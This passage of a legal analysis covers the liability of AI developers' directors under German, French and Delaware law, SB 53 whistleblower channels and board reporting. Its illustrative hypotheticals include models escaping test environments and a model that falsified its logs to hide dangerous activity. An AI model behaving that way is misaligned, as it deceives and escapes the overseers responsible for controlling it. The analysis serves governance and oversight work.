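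German courts derive the legality duty from this standard. Directors must obey the law themselves and see that the company does. A negligent breach makes them liable for the company's loss, and several rules make their position harder than that of directors in Delaware:

- If the parties dispute whether directors took due care, the directors have to prove that they did.
- The company's articles cannot excuse carelessness in advance, as a Delaware charter can.
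- Approval by the supervisory board does not protect the managers.
- The company normally cannot waive or settle its claim for three years. After that, the shareholders must approve, and holders of a tenth of the share capital can block the deal.

Section 93 also contains a business judgment rule, under which directors do not breach their duty if they make an "entrepreneurial decision" and can reasonably assume that they are well informed and acting in the company's interest. According to Roth's *Business Judgment Rule* (2012), Germany introduced this rule in 2005, based on the American one.

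The protection does not cover unlawful decisions, because directors have no discretion over whether to obey the law. Directors make an entrepreneurial decision when they choose between two effective filters for dangerous biology requests, but not when they release a model in the EU with no safeguards against a systemic risk, because Article 55 prohibits that.

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss KZR 74/23* (2025), an order of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, repeats that a manager who breaks the law breaches this duty even if the company benefits. The court cited its 2010 decision in a criminal case about Siemens's secret payments to a friendly employees' organization. Delaware law also forbids directors to break the law knowingly for profit, so German and Delaware law differ mainly over directors who didn't know.

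*Vorstandshaftung im Rechtsvergleich*, a set of German lecture slides comparing directors' liability across countries, draws a sharper contrast, stating that Delaware has no general legality duty and leaves most violations to the duty of care and the business judgment rule. This understates how strictly Delaware courts treat knowing violations, which they consider disloyal. The slides add that Texas recognizes a duty of obedience but holds directors liable only if they knowingly broke a law that binds the company. SpaceX's directors, who are subject to Texas law, are therefore in much the same position as Delaware directors on this point.

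German directors are not automatically liable when the company breaks the law. A director who misreads an unclear statute can escape liability if the mistake was not negligent. Since a 2011 decision, the Bundesgerichtshof has expected directors who rely on legal advice to choose an independent and qualified adviser, disclose all the relevant facts, and check that the answer is plausible. This defense would matter a great deal under Article 55 because the article's duty to mitigate is open-ended.

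The legality duty also covers only law, so breaking the voluntary Code of Practice does not by itself breach it.

### The duty to organize compliance

Apart from special rules for the financial sector, no German statute sets general compliance requirements for companies, as Taylor Wessing (2022) explains. But section 91 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to set up a monitoring system that detects threats to the company's existence early. Listed companies must also have an internal control and risk management system that suits their business and the risks they face.

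Section 91 could require more of an AI developer than the legality duty does, because a threat to the company's existence need not involve lawbreaking. If a model could escape and do enough damage to bankrupt its developer, the management board must be able to detect that danger early. *Marchand* may require something similar of Delaware boards.

### Siemens/Neubürger

The leading judgment on compliance systems is about bribery at Siemens, the German industrial group. According to Freshfields' *Compliance duties on German boards* (2023), it must be the most cited German decision on the subject.

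Siemens employees used secret funds and sham consulting contracts to bribe foreign officials. The management board received repeated warnings and reorganized the compliance system in 2004, but the bribery continued. Mondaq's *Responsibility of managing directors to ensure an effective and adequate compliance organisation* puts the resulting fines and penalties in Germany and the United States at about €1.2 billion.

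Siemens then pursued claims against its former directors. According to the company, its shareholders approved nine settlements with former members of its two boards in January 2010, along with an insurance settlement of up to €100 million. Two former managers refused to settle, so Siemens sued them. On December 10, 2013, the Munich Regional Court ordered one of them, former chief financial officer Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, to pay €15 million. The award apparently covered legal costs and illicit payments but not the fines.

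The court held that the management board must organize the company so that violations such as bribery do not occur. It did not need to find that Neubürger had paid or approved a bribe. How much the board must do depends on the company's size, its business, the countries it works in and any past suspicions. Grooterhorst, in *Commercial and company law*, summarizes the ruling as making board members responsible for whether the compliance system exists, operates and is efficient.

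Siemens had a compliance system, but it did not work well enough. Because suspicions of bribery kept recurring, the board should have reviewed the system's effectiveness and improved it, according to Schoenherr's *Responsibility of managing directors to ensure an effective and adequate compliance organisation*. The court also found it unclear who on the board was responsible for compliance. Neubürger could not excuse himself by saying he had failed to persuade his colleagues. He should have kept pressing them and, if necessary, gone to the supervisory board.

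In *Stone*, the directors' effort to set up a reporting system was enough to defeat the claim, whereas the Munich court asked whether the system worked. Suppose an AI developer's models escape from test environments three times in a year, and each time a board committee discusses the escape and accepts management's assurance that the problem is solved. Minutes of those meetings would help the directors a great deal in Delaware, but a judge in Munich would want to know why the board still trusted the system after the second escape.

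A trial court issued the judgment, and no higher court reviewed it because the parties settled, reportedly for €2.5 million. The judgment still made a vague duty somewhat more specific. *Aktienrechtliche Compliance-Pflichten* (Fleischer 2014), a review of the judgment, cites a commentary that had dismissed scholars' lists of such duties as more or less empty formulas.

The same court ruled on the subject again in September 2024, in a case about Wirecard, the payments company that collapsed in 2020. It ordered former board members to pay about €140 million over loans the company should not have made. Schulenburg, in *Increased liability for board members*, reads the ruling as setting stricter duties for lending and for how managers supervise one another.

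### Recovering a fine from the directors

The European Commission can fine a developer under the AI Act, but not its directors. A German company might try to recover the fine from the directors whose breach of duty caused it. The question of whether it can has now reached the EU's highest court in a case about a steel cartel.

A manager in a German steel group took part in price fixing from 2002 to 2015. In 2018 the national competition authority fined the manager €126,000 and the company €4.1 million. The company sued the manager to recover its fine, and its parent sued for about €1.1 million in investigation and legal costs. The Düsseldorf courts rejected both claims. According to FGvW, a German law firm, they reasoned that the fine would lose its purpose and much of its deterrent effect if the company could pass it on, especially since an insurer might then pay it. The point about insurance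 is weak in this case, because the manager's policy, which covered up to €25 million, excluded knowing breaches and the manager had joined the cartel deliberately.

The Bundesgerichtshof was more sympathetic to the company. It found no rule in German law that clearly bars recovery, and noted that the threat of personal liability gives managers a reason to obey the law. But European courts have disagreed on the question. An English court refused recovery in 2010, in a case about the supermarket chain Safeway. On February 11, 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof therefore asked the EU Court of Justice whether the EU's ban on cartels, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, forbids recovery.

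At the hearing on June 17, 2026, the Commission and the German government both wanted liability to stay with companies because they feared companies would otherwise escape their fines (Comte, 2026, *Execs’ own liability for corporate antitrust offenses occupies top EU court*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Christian Kersting, a law professor in Düsseldorf, takes the opposite view. In *Managerial liability for competition law fines* (2025), he argues that EU law may even require recovery, because managers need some reason to comply and the Commission cannot fine them personally. He considers €126,000 far too low for a cartel that lasted more than twelve years. He also points to the EU's NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity, which requires that managers can be held liable for certain failures.

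Kersting would let managers subtract the company's illegal profits from what they owe it. If a violation earned the company €30 million and led to a €50 million fine, the company could recover only €20 million from them. Otherwise it would get its whole fine back and keep the profits too.

Kersting's argument about incentives applies to the AI Act, since the Commission cannot fine an AI developer's directors either. The fear that companies will escape their fines by recovering them from directors seems exaggerated for the largest fines. No group of directors could repay €1 billion, so the company would bear most of a fine that size whatever the court decides.

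A ruling on cartel fines would not automatically settle whether companies can recover AI fines from their directors. Outside cartel law, the best precedent supports recovery. In October 2025 the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court held management board members personally liable for a fine under capital markets law, according to Heuking's *Recourse against managing directors for fines* (2026).

### The three grounds of liability in France

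Article L. 225-251 of the French Commercial Code applies to the *société anonyme*, the form that most large listed French companies take. It makes directors and the chief executive liable, to the company or to outsiders, on three grounds:

1. breaches of the laws and regulations applicable to *sociétés anonymes*
2. breaches of the company's articles
3. mismanagement

A breach of the AI Act fits the first ground only on a broad reading. The Act applies to a *société anonyme* that sells a model in the EU, but it also applies to every other kind of company that does so. On a narrow reading, the first ground covers only the rules written for *sociétés anonymes*, such as those on shareholder meetings and accounts.

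The third ground makes this dispute less important. A prudent director does not let the company break a law that governs its main product, so a court could treat the breach as mismanagement. The classification might still affect what a claimant must prove, because the violation is itself the fault under the first ground, whereas under the third the claimant must show that the directors managed the company badly. That is harder if they had a good compliance system and an employee concealed the problem. French courts also hesitate to second-guess commercial choices, although France has no statutory business judgment rule like Germany's.

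The claimant normally has to prove that a director was at fault and that the fault caused a loss. But when a board makes a wrongful decision, courts presume that each director who took part in it was individually at fault. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, adopted this rule in 2010 in a case about a failed bank, Crédit Martiniquais. Directors can rebut the presumption by showing that they acted prudently and diligently, in particular by opposing the decision, but staying silent is not enough.

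Since 2003, the Court of Cassation has generally required outsiders who sue a director, but not the company itself, to show an intentional and particularly serious fault that is incompatible with a director's normal functions. Someone injured in an attack that a model made possible would therefore find it hard to recover damages from directors who were merely careless.

French law does not appear to have settled whether a company can recover a regulatory fine from its directors. The directors could argue that a penalty is personal to the offender, much as the Düsseldorf courts reasoned.

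### Mistral AI and the simplified company form

Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, was a *société par actions simplifiée* (simplified joint-stock company) at the end of 2025. Founders like this form because they can arrange the company's management almost freely in its articles of association. The law requires a president but no board of directors.

Article L. 227-8 of the Commercial Code extends the rules on directors' liability in a *société anonyme* to the president and other executives of a simplified company. Mistral's president could therefore be liable for mismanagement if the company carelessly breached the AI Act.

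It is less certain who else counts as an executive. If the articles create a board that approves budgets and major releases, its members may count. If they create a committee that only gives advice, its members probably don't. An investor who joins either body would need to check the articles to know whether the risk falls on the president alone.

### One breach of Article 55 under three laws

Suppose a developer sells a model with systemic risk in the EU and prepares to release a much more capable version. The safety team has not tested the new version for biological weapons risk, and the old safeguards do not work on it. The company has a sound compliance system, and a compliance report to the directors mentions both facts on page 41. None of the directors reads that far, and they approve the release.

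The new version earns €40 million in extra profit because it comes out on time. The Commission then fines the company €100 million for breaching Article 55, and the company spends another €5 million on lawyers.

In Delaware, the directors would almost certainly pay nothing. They had a reporting system and overlooked a warning, which is careless but not disloyal.

In Germany, the directors would have to prove that they took due care, which would be hard if they approved a major release without reading the compliance report. If the company can recover the fine from them, it can claim €105 million, or €65 million after subtracting the profit. If it can't, it can claim only the €5 million in legal costs, and the directors would argue that the profit offsets those costs.

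Insurance might cover most of the €65 million, because the directors did not act knowingly. But under any policy the company buys for its managers, each manager must still bear at least 10 percent of the damage, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual pay. A manager with a fixed salary of €1 million would therefore have to pay at least €1.5 million personally, unless they had bought separate insurance for this share.

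A French court would probably find mismanagement, and it would presume that the directors who voted for the release were at fault. The company could claim its legal costs, and perhaps the fine.

Now suppose that the head of safety reads page 41 aloud and the directors approve the release anyway because they want the €40 million. They have knowingly let the company break the law, which would breach their duty under all three systems. If outside lawyers had instead studied the facts and wrongly advised that the old safeguards satisfied Article 55, directors who had good reason to trust the advice would probably not be liable under any of the three.

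| What the directors did | Delaware | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessly missed the warning | Not liable | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Read the warning and approved the release anyway | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Relied on careful but mistaken legal advice | Not liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |

In Germany, the supervisory board usually decides whether to sue managers, and since a 1997 ruling it has normally had to pursue claims that are likely to succeed. If it does nothing, shareholders who hold 1 percent of the share capital, or shares with a nominal value of €100,000, can ask a court for permission to sue on the company's behalf. In France, a single shareholder can bring the company's claim without anyone's permission, and neither the articles of association nor a shareholder vote can remove that right.

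## What the board would need to be told, and when

Directors may miss a warning on page 41 of a compliance report, and the AI laws do little to prevent this. They specify in detail what a developer must publish or send to regulators, but only California's SB 53 has an express rule about what a developer must send to its own directors.

### The quarterly rule and the anonymous channel

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to give certain employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. These employees can report information if they believe in good faith that it shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for frontier developers. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it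 must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

The rule doesn't require the directors to meet, discuss the disclosures or record what they decided, so a company could apparently comply by emailing them a file.

The rule also permits long delays. Suppose the company sends its first-quarter file on January 4, and on January 5 an engineer reports that a promised safeguard is missing. The next file isn't due until June 30. If the company releases the model in February, the directors could lawfully learn about the problem more than four months after the release.

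The exception for accused directors has gaps too. The company doesn't have to show them the complaint, but it still may, so a chief executive could read a complaint about their own conduct. If an employee alleges that the whole board knowingly approved an illegal release, the company doesn't have to show the complaint to any director, though a sensible company would send it to independent lawyers.

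SB 53's $1 million penalty doesn't seem to apply to this rule, which is in a separate part of the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, puts the maximum fine for violating California's whistleblower protections at $10,000. But the rule is still positive law, and directors can easily notice when the company breaks it. A director who has received nothing for two quarters can ask whether there were no complaints or the company forgot to send the file.

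### Who can use the channel

SB 53 guarantees the channel only to a "covered employee," someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, because this part of the law counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if it causes only property loss. On a narrower reading, the definition covers only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risk.

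Other employees have some protection under an older California law, which forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a legal violation. That law protects an engineer outside the safety team who reveals that the company has broken a promise in its framework, because breaking that promise violates SB 53, but it may not protect an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no promise. LawAI believes all employees can probably use the internal channel to report violations, but it isn't certain that companies will let them.

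Contractors are the most serious omission from SB 53's whistleblower protections. Developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior, and the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Earlier drafts of the bill protected contractors, but amendments in early September 2025 removed that protection. Federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads cover contractors as well as employees, and let them report any safety hazard.

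Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, telling the Public Press that some people might use these protections unfairly if too many had them, and that companies had reasonable concerns about their trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets may justify some limits on reports to outsiders, but it is a poor reason to restrict an internal channel, because a contractor who tells the company's own directors about a danger doesn't reveal secrets to a competitor.

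The law protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophe before it happens, as long as they have reasonable cause for concern, so the Public Press goes too far in suggesting that employees generally have no protection until someone has been hurt. The difficulty is how large a catastrophe they have to foresee. LawAI points out that a danger that might kill 49 people would not qualify. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the state could interpret the law in a way that makes up for some of its weaknesses.

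Directors should therefore ask how many people can use the channel. If a company with 5,000 staff treats only 30 as covered, the board can infer very little from a quarter without complaints. Those 30 may also doubt that the channel is anonymous, since management could probably guess who had complained. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the person who complained.

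### What the law requires and what is only good advice

SB 53 requires a developer to show its board only employees' disclosures and whatever else the developer has promised the board in its own framework. In its legal framework, for example, OpenAI promises to present material changes to a board committee. State regulators receive incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, but no state law requires directors to read them.

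The oversight duty fills part of this gap. After *Marchand*, a frontier developer's board probably needs a committee responsible for catastrophic risk, regular reports on whether the company is keeping the promises in its framework, and prompt notice of any event serious enough to report to a regulator. The duty doesn't set a format or frequency. A board that meets on the subject twice a year may have a weak system, but it has still made some effort.

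Law firms usually recommend more than this. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) advises boards to decide which committee oversees AI, who presents the information and how often. It also suggests comparing any warnings that software selects for the board with concerns from auditors and regulators, and recommends that directors learn more about AI. This is mostly sensible advice, but ignoring it is not bad faith. A director breaks no duty by never taking a course on AI, but may well break one by discovering that nobody checks whether the company follows its framework and doing nothing about it.

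The table shows one workable arrangement for a large developer. It assumes the board has a safety committee as well as an audit committee.

| Obligation | Who on the board | Document | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' disclosures | Every director not accused | The disclosures and the company's responses | Quarterly; urgent ones immediately | California law requires quarterly sharing; the rest is good practice |
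| Framework review | Safety committee | A list of every promise, who is responsible for it and whether the company is keeping it | Yearly, and before any material change | Oversight duty, and sometimes the framework itself |
| Decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Safety committee | A report on each promised test and safeguard, with outside evaluators' findings attached | Before the decision | Oversight duty for broken promises; the rest is good practice |
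| Internal-use summary | Safety committee | The summary sent to state regulators | Quarterly | Oversight duty to know that the company sends it; reading it is good practice |
| Critical safety incident | Committee chair, then the full board | The incident report and the planned response | The same day for the chair; within days for the board | Oversight duty |
| Illinois audit | Audit committee | The auditor's full report and management's reply | Yearly from 2028 | Oversight duty |
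| EU duties | Safety committee | Reports on new models and serious incidents, and letters from the AI Office | As the company sends or receives them | Oversight duty, and the Code of Practice if the company has signed it |

### One year of board papers

Here is how this might work in 2027 for a developer that sells its models in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

In January, the general counsel gives the safety committee a list of the 60 promises in the company's framework. The list names the executive responsible for each one and notes the evidence that the company is keeping it. Three are overdue, and the committee asks when they will be met. The general counsel also confirms that the company has filed its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois.

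On February 22, a week before a planned release, the committee receives a two-page report on the new model. The company has finished eleven of the twelve steps the framework requires. The twelfth, a filter for dangerous biology requests, doesn't yet work in the version for business customers. The committee delays that version until March 20.

At the end of March, the directors receive the first quarterly file, with a copy of the latest internal-use summary. The file contains one employee disclosure, from a tester who says a senior research executive pressed the team to rerun a test until the model passed. The committee chair has known about the disclosure since February, because the company sends urgent ones to the chair immediately. The accused executive, who is an officer, doesn't receive the file.

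On May 4, engineers find clear evidence that a model used inside the company has falsified its logs to hide dangerous activity. The committee chair hears about it that afternoon. The company must report the incident to New York and Illinois by May 7 and to California by May 19. The committee meets on May 6, restricts the model's internal use and reads the draft report before the company files it. The second quarterly file, at the end of June, includes an update on the fix.

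In August, the EU's AI Office asks for information about the same incident. The committee sees the request and the company's answer, and checks that the answer is consistent with what the company told California. The third quarterly file follows in September.

In October, the committee does its yearly review of the framework. Management wants to drop one of the promised tests because it says a newer one is better. Before agreeing, the committee asks an outside evaluator whether that is true, and the company publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. In November, the audit committee chooses an independent auditor for the first Illinois audit. The last quarterly file arrives in December.

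The board would therefore receive ten sets of papers in a year with one major release, or fifteen in a year with six. Directors of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can manage that much reading, especially if each set starts with a page on what has gone wrong.

### What developers' boards receive now

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found board-level oversight by a risk committee at only three of the twelve developers whose frameworks they scored. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 percent on this measure, but Anthropic scored only 25 percent, so counting it as the third is generous. Anthropic's board approved changes to its safety policy and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but the policy named no risk committee.

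The other nine scored 10 percent or less. Google DeepMind's framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies." Amazon promised to report worrying test results to senior executives but did not mention the board. xAI and Cohere described no structured reporting to senior management or directors.

OpenAI has the strongest arrangement on paper. Under its Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management and review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. At the end of 2025, this committee belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and could halt a release. The operating company's directors owe a separate oversight duty, so they also need to see what the committee learns. The two boards had nearly the same members at that point, which made this easier.

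OpenAI's history also shows why a board can't rely on its formal powers alone. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, which would have left it little chance to check the safeguards beforehand.

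Anthropic became a public company on November 19, 2026. According to its registration statement, the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors, though it still needs an independent audit committee. Nasdaq does not require any company to have a safety committee.

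Much of the debate about the listing has been about who could stop a dangerous release. In the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports that one of the board's seven seats was vacant in October and that the chief executive could break ties. If so, the chief executive would have decided an even split over delaying a release. Mowshowitz believes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target.

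For the oversight duty, what directors know matters as much as whether they can win a vote. A director elected by the trust owes the same duty as one elected by the founders. If either learns that the company is about to break a promise in its framework, being outnumbered does not excuse staying silent. The director can object, ask for the minutes to record the objection and, if necessary, resign.

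Delaware law also requires Anthropic and OpenAI, as public benefit corporations, to report to their shareholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted their stated purposes. Experts quoted by ABC News say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure this. If the directors chose something countable, such as the share of promised safety tests that the company completed before each release, they would have a reason to ask for that figure, which would also be useful to shareholders.

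None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A board that receives those findings only through management can't be sure they are complete. The simplest remedy is to let the evaluator send the full report directly to the safety committee.

### How shareholders obtain board records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, which includes investigating possible wrongdoing. They need some evidence that creates a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, but they don't have to prove it. California's complaint against OpenAI might well be enough for an OpenAI shareholder. Since Anthropic listed, anyone who buys one of its shares has been able to use section 220 too.

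Shareholders once had a good chance of obtaining emails if a company's formal records were inadequate. Boeing gave shareholders hundreds of thousands of pages, including directors' emails, before they sued over the 737 MAX crashes.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail, and the records must be specifically related to that purpose. They can normally inspect only certain formal documents. The most useful in an oversight case are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received for actions they took. To get anything else, such as emails, shareholders must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. If a public company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest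 equivalent.

The new limits could be a particular problem in red-flag cases, which are about directors who did nothing. Suppose a safety committee sees slides showing that a model falsified its logs. Shareholders can clearly inspect the slides if the committee votes to restrict the model. But if the committee takes no action, the company could argue that shareholders therefore can't inspect them. Courts may well reject this argument, because it would reward a board for ignoring a warning, but the wording allows it.

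Similarly, employees' disclosures may not count as materials for any board action if the company emails them to the directors every quarter but the board never discusses them. Shareholders would then find it harder to prove that a warning had reached the board, even though California law required the company to send it.

### Why minutes decide many cases

Now that emails are harder to get, oversight cases depend even more on board minutes. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case can't ask the directors what they discussed, so the minutes are often the best evidence.

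Gaps in board minutes can hurt directors badly. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a case about the electric vehicle company Kandi, the Court of Chancery said that if a company can't produce a document that would be expected to exist if an event had occurred, shareholders are entitled to the inference that it did not occur. If an AI developer's directors have a long, serious conversation about biological weapons risk over dinner, but the minutes for that quarter cover only revenue and data centers, a judge may infer that the conversation never took place.

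Good records can also end a case early. In 2021, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Marriott's directors over a huge theft of hotel guests' data (*Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*). The judge wrote that companies increasingly need oversight systems for cybersecurity, as Bafus and colleagues note. But Marriott's board had received regular reports on the subject and hired outside experts, so the shareholders could not show bad faith.

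Minutes can be short, but they should record who presented the report, what it warned about, what the directors asked and what they decided. If the directors accept a risk, the minutes should give the reason. An entry like "The committee discussed safety" is nearly useless because it doesn't show whether anyone mentioned the missing filter.

Bafus and colleagues advise caution about using AI to write board minutes, an option that may tempt directors of a company with its own models. AI transcription tools can attribute a remark to the wrong director, and people tend to speak less freely when software is recording them. A full transcript may also become evidence in a lawsuit, and the company could lose its right to keep a lawyer's advice confidential if it stores that advice in a system outside its control.

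### Whether the reports would make models safer

All this reporting may protect directors from lawsuits without making any model safer. Boeing's directors won their 2026 case partly because they had received so many routine reports. A developer's board could read its reports every quarter, record that it had done so, and approve the same releases it would have approved without them.

Outside reviews may not solve the problem. When Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's safety policy, the company promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." The Illinois audits will have much the same limit.

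The criticism is largely right about lawful risks, which directors may accept no matter how clearly a report describes them. Nobody appears to have measured whether developers with better-informed boards release safer models.

Reports can still do some good when they force directors to make a decision that management would rather avoid. If a board reads before a launch that "biosecurity safeguards are on track," it will probably approve the release. Suppose it instead reads that the framework promises a filter in every product, that the filter doesn't work in the version for business customers, and that the launch is on March 1. The directors must then delay that version, publicly withdraw the promise, or knowingly let the company break the law. Both reports take the same effort to write, but only the second gives the directors a strong reason to act.

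The content of reports to the board therefore matters more than their number. Each report should start with broken promises, then cover tests that the model nearly failed and objections from staff or outside evaluators, with exact figures throughout.

Frank reports to the board carry a legal risk because shareholders can often inspect them. Company lawyers may therefore soften the reports, or keep the worst news in emails among executives, which the 2025 amendments make harder for shareholders to obtain. Directors can counter this by meeting the head of safety regularly without other executives present, as audit committees often do with internal auditors. They should record in the minutes that they met and what they decided to do about any warning.

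A board that prefers not to know won't arrange such meetings, and having a committee that regularly receives reassuring reports would probably protect its directors from a claim that they failed to set up a reporting system.
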